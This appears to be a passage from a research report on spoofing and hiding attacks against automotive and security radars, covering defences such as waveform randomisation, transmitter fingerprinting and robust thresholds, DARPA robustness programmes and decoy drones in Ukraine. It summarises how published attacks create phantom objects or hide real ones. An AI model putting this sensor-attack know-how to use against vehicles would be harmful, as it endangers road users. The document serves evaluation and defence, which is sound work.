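| *Who is in Control?* (2020) | Radar of a self-driving test car | Five road scenarios | The radar's settings | Obstacles that did not exist, and real ones in false places |
| *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) | 77 GHz reference radar for car development | Both devices still, 4 m apart | The main chirp settings | Several slow false objects, while real ones vanished |
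| MadRadar, standing | Software-defined radio at 1.5 GHz | Devices 15 m apart, a car driving away at 9 m/s | Positions and speeds, but not the settings | No car, or a car coming closer |
| MadRadar, moving | The same | Cars at 13 and 4.5 m/s | The same | The attacking car approaching when it was pulling away |
| mmVeil (2025) | 60 GHz security radar | Robot approaching at 0.3 m/s, from 15 to 10 m | The radar's position, resolution and threshold settings | Nothing moving in 44 per cent of frames |

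### From the test car to the open road

*Who is in Control?* is the only one of the four papers that tested how the false echoes affected the vehicle's behavior. In its field experiments, they caused a self-driving Lincoln MKZ to make dangerous driving decisions. Hunt and colleagues note that the attack could fake the direction of an echo, but that the attacker needed full knowledge of the radar's settings.

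In the 2022 trial, the attacking device could not stay synchronised with the victim radar because the clocks of the two identical devices drifted apart unless a cable linked them. An unsynchronised attack still made the victim report false objects, both nearer and farther away than the attacking device. The paper gives their speed as both 0.016 m/s and 0.5 km/h, which differ by a factor of about nine, though both are well below walking pace. Some of the false detections came from the attacker's signal reflecting off the surroundings, so a spoofing simulator would need to include these reflections.

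Two transmitting antennas also made the victim radar detect two false objects at the same range but different angles. This makes lack of width a less reliable sign of a false car, at least at short range. Antennas far enough apart to span 10 degrees at 4 m span less than 1 degree at 50 m.

MadRadar estimated the victim radar's settings from a few frames of its signal. In the trial with two moving cars, the victim radar lost the attacking car and reported a car approaching from 100 m at about 12 m/s. The real car reappeared when the attack stopped.

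Duke University's announcement, *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate* (Kingery, 2024), says the team demonstrated every attack on "real-world radar systems in actual cars moving at roadway speeds". This is misleading. The victim was a general-purpose radio programmed to act as a radar, and it could separate objects only if they were at least about 6 m apart in range. The team processed the radar's signals afterwards, so no car reacted to them. In several demonstrations, the victim and the attacker were stationary.

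The best accuracy figures come from simulation. For a simulated short-range car radar, 90 per cent of the successful false objects appeared within 1.09 m and 0.12 m/s of the intended values. In 100 hardware trials, the corresponding figures were 9.67 m and 1.80 m/s. Much of the difference is due to the coarser radar used in the hardware trials. When Hunt and colleagues simulated the same 100 scenarios, the hardware range errors were slightly smaller than the simulated ones, but the speed errors were larger. They attribute the larger speed errors to phase noise (small random fluctuations in the radio's oscillator), which the simulation left out. A spoofing detector trained on those simulated signals could not learn to use phase noise as a clue.

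Han and colleagues report that the mmSpoof device by Vennam and colleagues worked against commercial automotive radars at more than 100 m. The device alters the victim radar's own signal and reflects it back, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the radar, according to UC San Diego's *Team Develops New Attacker Device to Improve Autonomous Car Safety*. A defence that detects only spoofers that generate their own signal may therefore miss it.

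### Challenge and response

*Who is in Control?* proposes two defences, one of which is the challenge-response scheme that varies the starting frequency, slope and phase of the chirps. A spoofer that prepared its signal from earlier chirps sends back a signal with the old values, and the mixer turns the mismatch into an error that the radar can detect.

These errors can be large. Suppose a chirp lasts 40 microseconds and its frequency rises by 100 MHz per microsecond. If the spoofer's slope is wrong by 1 per cent, the false tone drifts by 40 MHz during the chirp, which corresponds to 60 m of range. Much of the tone falls outside the receiver's filter, and the rest forms a smear instead of a peak. A starting frequency that is wrong by 10 MHz moves the false object by 15 m. If the radar randomly changes its starting frequency every frame, the false object jumps back and forth in range.

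Hunt and colleagues tested a simple form of randomisation on hardware, in which the victim radar shifted the start of each frame by a random amount, typically about one microsecond. A timing error of that size displaces a false object by 150 m, so the ordinary attack could no longer place false objects accurately. The attacker's program then detected the randomisation and spread its energy over about 1,000 m of range and 200 m/s of speed. This no longer created a believable false car, but it still hid the real one.

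Randomisation therefore protected the radar from false objects but not from attacks that hide real ones. It may still have made hiding attacks easier to detect. The ordinary hiding attack adds energy only around one object, and Hunt and colleagues think a monitor of the overall noise level would be unlikely to detect it. The broader attack should raise the noise across much of the range-Doppler map. A radar that detected this rise could at least warn the car that its data were unreliable, although the team did not test such a monitor.

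Duke's announcement recommends that carmakers randomise their radars' settings, but doesn't mention that the team's own attack partly overcame this defence. Hunt and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no commercial millimetre-wave radar supported this kind of randomisation. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* favours varying the starting frequency, but says that this would need extra hardware and that the evidence for it came only from simulation.

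*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip with a built-in check against spoofing for lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The chip sends pulses in pairs, with a random interval and a random ratio of strengths, and accepts only echoes that match both. Applied to measured sensor data from a spoofing attack that injected rapid laser pulses into the receiver, the check protected 73 per cent of the points, compared with none without it. A device that returned each pair after a short delay would preserve both the interval and the ratio, so it would probably pass the check, much as a radar repeater can return a random chirp.

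### Fingerprints of a transmitter

The other defence in *Who is in Control?* keeps the waveform unchanged and checks the signal for traces of the spoofer's electronics. Every transmitter differs slightly from others in how its oscillator fluctuates, how far its frequency sweeps deviate from a straight line, and how its amplifier distorts the signal. Engineers call this pattern of faults a radio-frequency fingerprint.

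Phase noise illustrates why a true echo should differ from a false one. The outgoing signal and the true echo come from the same oscillator, a fraction of a microsecond apart. Slow fluctuations affect both almost equally and cancel in the mixer. For a fluctuation of frequency f and an echo delay τ, the share of the oscillator's noise power that remains is

4 sin²(πfτ)

For an object 50 m away and a fluctuation at 10 kHz, about 0.04 per cent of the radar's own phase noise power remains after the radar mixes the echo with its transmitted signal. A spoofer with its own oscillator adds noise that does not cancel in this way.

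*Who is in Control?* looks for such fingerprints with its one-class support vector machine, which calculates a score

g(x) = Σ α_i · k(x_i, x) − ρ

where x holds the features of the new signal and each x_i those of a genuine training signal. The function k measures how similar the two are, and training sets the weights α_i and the threshold ρ. The detector flags a signal if its score is negative, which means that it resembles the genuine examples too little.

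Training this way requires no spoofed signals. A manufacturer could record many genuine echoes, so the scarcity of real attacks matters much less than it does for a classifier that must learn both genuine and spoofed signals. However, this method also treats unfamiliar genuine echoes as suspicious. An ageing oscillator, a hot day or a wet radar cover could change the features of genuine echoes, so the training recordings would have to include such conditions.

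Even a low false-alarm rate can produce frequent alarms. The standard one-class method lets a developer choose roughly what share of the training signals may fall outside the boundary. If that share is 1 per cent and the radar checks one signal per frame, 33 frames a second would produce a false alarm about every three seconds. Requiring three flagged frames in a row would reduce this to about one every eight hours, but only if the errors were independent, and they may not be, because a change in temperature can affect every frame for minutes.

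True and spoofed signals were clearly separated in the study's test, but they might not be with a device like mmSpoof, which returns the radar's own signal. Much of the oscillator noise should then cancel, as it does in a true echo. The device's circuits may leave other traces, but a detector would have to be sensitive to them. An attacker who knew about the check could also buy a better oscillator.

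### A threshold that is harder to raise

Checking suspicious echoes does not reveal a real object that an attack has hidden. MadRadar and mmVeil both hide objects by raising the detection threshold around them, so changing how a radar calculates that threshold might help defend against such attacks.

The usual method averages the power in the neighbouring cells. With N neighbours of average power Ī and an accepted false-alarm probability P for an empty cell, the threshold is

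T = N · (P^(−1/N) − 1) · Ī

The security radar in the mmVeil trial used P = 0.00001, and its stated window contains 56 neighbours. The threshold is therefore about 12.8 times their average, or 0.23 times their sum. Five neighbouring echoes as strong as the target's raise the threshold to 1.14 times the target's strength, so the radar doesn't detect the target.

A threshold based on the median is much harder to manipulate. Five strong cells out of 56 hardly change the median, and an attacker would have to fill about half the cells to raise it substantially. Akinwale and colleagues found that using the median nearly eliminated the effect of their attack, though they give no figure. Two other common variants, which use fewer neighbours, made hiding slightly easier. The researchers warn that a more elaborate set of reflectors could fill more cells, but they did not test one against the median.

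The 2022 trial, which compared a threshold set by averaging the neighbours with one set by ranking them and taking the value three quarters of the way up, is less encouraging. When the attacker transmitted noise, the averaged threshold lost all the real objects, and the ranked threshold kept only a metal corner reflector, which returns an exceptionally strong echo. In a test with false objects, the ranked threshold reported three objects where the averaged one reported one. A threshold that better keeps real objects from being hidden may therefore let more false objects through.

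Both thresholds in that trial were also very low. The stated false-alarm probability was 0.39, which puts the averaging threshold slightly below the average power of the neighbouring cells. The paper describes its settings as common among manufacturers, but with that probability more than a third of the cells containing only noise would pass. False objects were therefore easy to register, and the trial is weak evidence that they would pass a stricter threshold. Hunt and colleagues tested MadRadar only against averaging. They expect it to work against other thresholds too, but left testing this to future work.

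Even with averaging, mmVeil hid the robot in only 44 per cent of frames. In the other 56 per cent, the radar detected something moving, possibly the reflectors themselves. At 40 frames a second, that is an average of 22 detections a second. An alarm that needed only a few detections would probably have sounded, unless the hidden frames came in long runs. The published averages do not show whether they did. In a corridor, where echoes from the walls disturbed the arrangement, the robot was hidden in 34 per cent of frames. A person carrying the reflectors was hidden in only 15 per cent, or 39 per cent with radar-absorbing foam on the chest.

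Success also depended on the radar's resolution. Across fifteen combinations of range and speed resolution, the hidden share varied from 0 to 46 per cent. An operator could choose a more resistant combination, as Akinwale and colleagues suggest. However, the zeros mean only that the team's search found no suitable arrangement of reflectors, and a better search might find one.

They also suggest replacing the threshold with a neural network, since the intruder remains easy to see in the range-Doppler map. But a network could introduce a new weakness. In *TileMask*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) attacked neural radar detectors with cheap objects of simple geometric shapes. Akinwale and colleagues say the attack can make a vehicle ignore real objects or react to ones that do not exist. A network for intrusion detection would therefore need its own tests with deceptive objects.

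### Signal strength and other sensors

The 2022 attack unavoidably raised the background noise, so the team suggested watching for an unusual rise in received power. They were more sceptical of Komissarov and Wool's proposal to look for a few weak chirps at the start of a frame, because the 2022 attack raised the noise evenly. The team tested neither check.

Comparing radar with a camera or lidar is a commonly proposed defense, but the result depends on how the car combines their readings. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* points out that safety systems tend to act if any one sensor detects a danger. Under that rule, a phantom on the radar can trigger braking even if the camera shows an empty road. If two sensors had to agree, a radar phantom alone would not trigger braking, but an attacker could prevent braking by hiding a real car from only one of them. A car may need different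 rules for phantoms and hidden cars, such as slowing gently while it checks for confirmation.

### Learning from simulated spoofing

None of the defences tested in these trials was trained on simulated false echoes. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no radar detector trained on simulated spoofing and tested on transmitted signals, but one may exist. For instance, *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) cites mmGuard, a countermeasure to physical attacks on millimetre-wave radar.

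The MadRadar trials would be a good starting point for the missing experiment, since the team has both simulated and physical versions of the same 100 scenarios. Researchers could train one detector on the unmodified simulated signals and another on those signals with realistic phase noise added. Testing both on the hardware recordings would show whether the phase noise helps. They would then have to repeat the test with a different spoofer, because a detector could learn the phase noise of one radio.

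### How much testing a defence would need

The trials show that real signals and reflectors can deceive real receivers, but they provide much less evidence about how often an attack would succeed in traffic. In the 2022 trial, the attacker and the victim were the same model of radar, which made it easy to match the waveform. MadRadar's accuracy test used a single radar configuration, and the chirps in its 1,500 attacked frames total little more than three minutes. mmVeil's ten main runs lasted about as long.

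Sessions this short can demonstrate an attack but not that a defence is fit for a car. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector causes fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a developer needs about 3,000 hours of ordinary driving with none. The driving would have to cover different cities, seasons and units of the radar. Testing for missed attacks requires variety more than time. It needs several kinds of spoofer, operated by people who know the defence and do not tell the defenders when they will begin. In each of these trials, one team ran both the attack and the defence. Hunt and colleagues let their attacker respond to randomisation, but Akinwale and colleagues tested the median threshold only against reflectors arranged to defeat averaging.

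## Military test programmes and battlefield observation

Armed forces can afford independent attackers, which the automotive radar trials lacked, and in war they face opponents who choose their own methods. Three programmes run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, are relevant to how trained models cope with such opponents, but the agency has published mostly their aims, budgets and schedules, and hardly any measurements of how a model performs under deception.

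### TRACE and GARD

DARPA justified the Target Recognition and Adaption in Contested Environments (TRACE) programme by saying that an adversary can use sophisticated decoys and background traffic to defeat target recognition. Both people and machines raised too many false alarms when reading radar images, so pilots had to fly close enough to identify a target by eye before firing. TRACE was meant to put an accurate, low-power target recognition system on the aircraft, next to the radar.

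According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA TRACE program using advanced algorithms, embedded computing for radar target recognition* (2015), the US Air Force gave Deep Learning Analytics a $6 million contract for this work. One goal was to learn new targets quickly from few measured examples, the problem that synthetic SAR images are meant to solve. The company planned to use advances in modelling radar signatures, so it may have computed some of its training images. The 42-month project was to end with a flight demonstration using SAR images at one-foot (0.3 m) resolution, the same as in MSTAR.

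That period would have ended around January 2019. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists flight demonstrations of radar target recognition planned for 2018 and 2019. It does not name TRACE, although the aims and dates fit. DARPA's page on TRACE now records only that the programme is complete. The only measured result found in a search came from the contractor, whose prototype could process about 200 frames per second on a commercial NVIDIA processor, according to Defense Daily. That figure does not measure how accurately the prototype distinguishes targets from decoys.

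In the same budget document, DARPA made a rare official remark on replayed radar signals, writing that the spread of digital radio frequency memory (DRFM) had made sensors less effective. In response, it funded an airborne laser and infrared system to detect and identify targets without radio waves. Replay was evidently a practical concern by 2018, but DARPA did not state in the document how often it succeeded or whether anyone had tried to train a radar model to resist it.

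DARPA's *GARD* describes the programme behind the Armory test software as a search for defences that work against whole categories of attack instead of one attack each. The programme also produced a toolbox of attacks and defences, the *APRICOT* photographs and a set of sample defences for researchers to practise on. In March 2024, DARPA official Matt Turek said that some of these tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. Turek called the defences state of the art. The handover made the tools available for military use, but it is not evidence that they protected a system in the field.

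### SABER's starting point

DARPA's *SABER*, on its current programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, states that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and that the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems therefore remain largely unknown. The statement concerns attacks on machine-learning models, not the ordinary decoys and jamming that armies have used for decades.

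*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA's call for bids, explains that most earlier studies gave the attacker clean control of the model's input and full access to its parameters, which an opponent in the field cannot count on. DARPA therefore treats published success rates as an upper bound on success in the field. This is a reasonable rule of thumb but too strong as a general claim. In Yuan and Zhang's photographs, for example, printed patches often worked better than digitally pasted copies.

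DARPA's SABER programme funds companies to develop attack techniques, which a government team uses against vehicles that other groups have already built. DARPA told bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities but "not interested in defense". The vehicles' developers will receive feedback, but improving their systems is outside the programme. SABER will therefore test training on synthetic data only if one of those developers has used it.

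### The planned exercises

The plan covers 24 months, starting with four months of preparation. In the first exercise, which lasts nine months, attackers try to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, also nine months long, they try to make a rotor drone's reconnaissance or strike missions fail. Each exercise contains four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. The attackers use only existing tools in the first experiment, which provides a baseline for the other three.

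Attackers may place objects or printed patches in the scene, transmit signals that corrupt a sensor's data, or break into the software. They may also poison the data used to retrain the model. An attack counts only if it works through the AI components, so taking over the steering directly would not count. DARPA plans to vary how easy the attacks are to notice.

The attackers' knowledge will also vary. DARPA's answers list white-box, grey-box (normally meaning partial knowledge), black-box and hidden-box access. DARPA does not define "hidden-box" there, but it probably means that the attacker cannot even send the system test inputs, since the bidder had asked about "no box". In the call for bids, DARPA says that the attackers will receive no passwords or model parameters in advance, but does not explain how this fits with white-box tests. The attackers may get more information for some runs,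 or may have to steal it first.

This design is better than the automotive trials' in two ways. The attackers learn from each experiment but do not exchange information with the vehicle's operators during it. Also, if the same vehicle faces attackers with different levels of knowledge, the results will show how much protection secrecy provides. The SAR studies could only estimate this by trying an attack designed for one network on another.

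DARPA will score the attackers by

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

where ARTE stands for AI red team effectiveness. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights θ add up to 1. The targets are increases of 10, 20 and 40 per cent over the baseline in the second, third and fourth experiments.

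A higher score does not necessarily mean a more harmful attack. If the weights are equal, an attacked vehicle keeps 80 per cent of its normal speed, and time and cost are both 0.6, the score is 1.5. Halving the attackers' time and cost raises the score by more than 40 per cent, although the vehicle is no slower. To judge the vehicle's robustness, readers would need P on its own.

Average speed is also an incomplete measure of deception. A phantom obstacle can lower it by making the vehicle brake, but an attack that hides a real obstacle may not lower it until the vehicle hits the obstacle.

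### Does SABER test radar?

The sensors depend on the vehicle, and DARPA's documents are not entirely consistent about them. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the programme manager's slides for bidders, lists the sensors in a table. The call for bids gives nearly the same list. A bidder gave a shorter list in a question that DARPA published with its answers. DARPA neither confirmed nor corrected that list and replied only that the attackers would have to consider several sensors.

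| Where the list appears | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Call for bids | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar and radar ("likely") | Optical and thermal only ("likely") |
| Bastian's slides | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar and a vegetation index | Optical, with thermal optional |
| A bidder's question | Colour cameras and lidar | Colour and thermal cameras |

The bidder called the ground vehicle RACER, after an earlier DARPA programme for fast off-road driving. DARPA's *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022) says those vehicles carry radar, lidar and several kinds of camera. If the bidder was right about the vehicle, it probably has a radar. It is unclear whether its perception software relies on that radar or whether anyone will try to spoof it. The attackers may find it easier to target the vehicle's several lidars and cameras instead. The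 drone exercise is unlikely to test radar.

RACER also used simulation. DARPA hired two companies to build physics-based virtual terrain where teams could test parts of their driving software, and it gave the teams more than 100 terabytes of recorded sensor data for training. The announcement does not identify a perception model trained on synthetic data.

### No published results by December 2026

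DARPA had planned to start its Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme in November 2025. SAM Daily (2026) reproduces the official notice of a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems, dated 1 February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. Kitware leads work on physical attacks and will take part in field tests.

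If the 24 months began with the BAE contract, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and three of its four experiments were due by the end of November 2026. The drone exercise would follow from March to November 2027. Searches up to December 2026 found no results from any of the experiments, and it is not publicly known whether they took place on time.

SABER's results may never be published in full because the programme involves work classified as secret, everyone at the exercises needs a security clearance, and participants need DARPA's approval to publish.

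### Decoys and deception in Ukraine

Test programmes have to imitate an opponent. In war the opponent is real, but nobody controls the conditions. Maurin (2026) brings together several kinds of evidence in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks. Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk and discloses an interest as the founder of a company that develops decoys.

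According to Maurin's eyewitness account, Ukrainian troops in January 2025 did not know whether they still held a certain trench. Maurin pretended over the radio to be calling for help from inside it, knowing that Russian forces were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to search the trench, apparently with a prisoner. The call deceived the people listening, and the thermal camera, the only sensor in the account, worked correctly and showed their reaction.

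The reports on decoy drones are second-hand but more relevant to radar spoofing. Russia sends unarmed drones of foam or wood alongside armed ones. The decoys carry a Luneburg lens, a passive device that returns a strong radar echo, so that they resemble an armed Shahed drone closely enough for defenders to treat them as a threat. Maurin cites media reports that half of the drones launched at Ukraine were decoys. He also links to a report by the news agency Ukrinform, which attributes a figure of about 40 per cent to the Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat. The two figures may refer to different periods.

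These drones work in the same way as the planted reflector, so comparing range with Doppler speed or using a random waveform would not expose them. A recogniser would have to use another difference, such as the propeller's return or how the echo changes with viewing angle.

Maurin's argument about cost is commentary. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least 50 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine responded with cheaper interceptors such as the Sting, a $2,500 drone, which improve the defender's cost ratio even if nobody gets better at recognising decoys.

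Firing interceptors at decoys does not prove that the decoys fooled an automated classifier, because the commander may have chosen to shoot at everything out of caution. Suppose 100 drones approach, half of them decoys, and a classifier correctly labels 90 per cent of the decoys but mistakes 5 per cent of the armed drones for decoys. Trusting it would save 45 interceptors but let two or three armed drones through, so a commander might reasonably shoot at all 100.

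Maurin describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". The essay's hypothesis is that a decoy works best when it first appears, because a system trained on confirmed examples can learn its signature. Synthetic data might help to shorten the time before the system learns it, since engineers could simulate a captured decoy from many angles before they had recorded many in flight. Maurin gives no example of anyone doing this.

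### A claim of use, without a test of deception

None of these accounts reports how an identified model trained on synthetic data performed under deception. The nearest is a vendor's description of its own product. EMSI's *Deep Learning Radar Automated Target Recognition (ATR)* says that the company trains radar recognisers on a mixture of labelled recordings and synthetic targets superimposed on operational SAR images, and that they are "tested and deployed" on operational images of foreign sites. EMSI argues that images from US test ranges are too clean to prepare a recogniser for such scenes. This agrees with published work on MSTAR, in which the background mattered a great deal.

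If the claim is accurate, synthetic training is now in use outside the laboratory. A customer would need separate scores for genuine vehicles, decoys and empty ground to judge how well a system trained this way resists deception.

### What silence can and cannot show

Armies have reason to keep both good and bad results secret. An army that can recognise a decoy benefits if the enemy keeps building it, and one whose recogniser fails wants to hide the weakness. Suppose an army would withhold a success 95 per cent of the time and a failure 98 per cent of the time. Someone who initially thought success and failure equally likely should raise the probability of failure only from 50 to about 51 per cent after hearing nothing. The absence of SABER results is therefore almost no evidence either way, particularly so soon after the first experiments were due.

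The cases that become public are a biased sample. A decoy that draws a missile leaves wreckage and a story about wasted money, whereas one that the defenders recognise and ignore may go unreported. Companies that sell decoys or recognisers also have reasons to publicise their successes. A report that 40 decoys were shot down does not show how often the deception worked unless it also gives the total number used, which could be 40 or 400.

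Even complete counts would not isolate the effect of synthetic training, because software, crews, decoys and tactics all change together in wartime. If fewer decoys draw fire in autumn than in spring, the cause could be a better model, more experienced operators or a shortage of missiles. Isolating the effect requires comparing two versions of a recogniser, one trained with the synthetic data and one without, against the same mixture of decoys and real targets.

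SABER supplies part of the missing comparison, because its score requires measuring a vehicle's performance with and without an attack, but it does not require a second vehicle with a different defence. An army could compare defences by running the old and new recognisers on the same stored radar recordings, once it had established from wreckage which drones were decoys. The recordings would come from a real opponent, but one who had not adapted to the new recogniser.
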